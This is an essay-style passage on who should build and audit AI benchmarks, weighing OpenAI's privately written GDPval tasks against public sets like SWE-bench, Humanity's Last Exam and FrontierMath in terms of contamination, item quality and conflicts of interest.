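OpenAI argues for tests that experts write privately, and gives GDPval as an example. SWE-bench took its items from public code that developers also use for training, so models had seen some of the answers. A task that a nurse or lawyer writes from scratch has no solution on the web. This is a good reason to avoid reusing public material, but not to keep the work in-house, since Epoch also commissioned original problems. The 1,100 unpublished GDPval tasks are also hidden only from OpenAI's rivals, since OpenAI itself holds them.

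A company can also pay specialists by contract and reject poor work, while an open call depends on prizes and goodwill. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes an announcement in which FutureHouse blamed the exam's errors on its incentives. But SWE-bench Verified also had faulty items, even though three paid developers had approved each one. Knowing what to look for may have helped more in finding faults. By 2026, OpenAI's auditors had records of how strong models failed each item, which the developers did not have in 2024.

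People usually argue for outside benchmarks on the grounds that a company should not evaluate its own models. GDPval partly weakens that argument, because OpenAI published a result in which a competitor's model won. One such result doesn't rule out that a company drops less flattering tests without disclosing them. An outside organisation with several funders has less to lose from an awkward score, although FrontierMath shows that a single sponsor can limit what an outside organisation says.

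Shared projects can combine a company's money with outside control. For example, OpenAI could pay engineers to screen a coding benchmark while the academics who built it decide which items to keep and publish their reasons. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI asked the wider research community for new tests that experienced developers write specifically for AI models. Writing such tests would cost more than collecting old bug reports, and later audits would still need funding.
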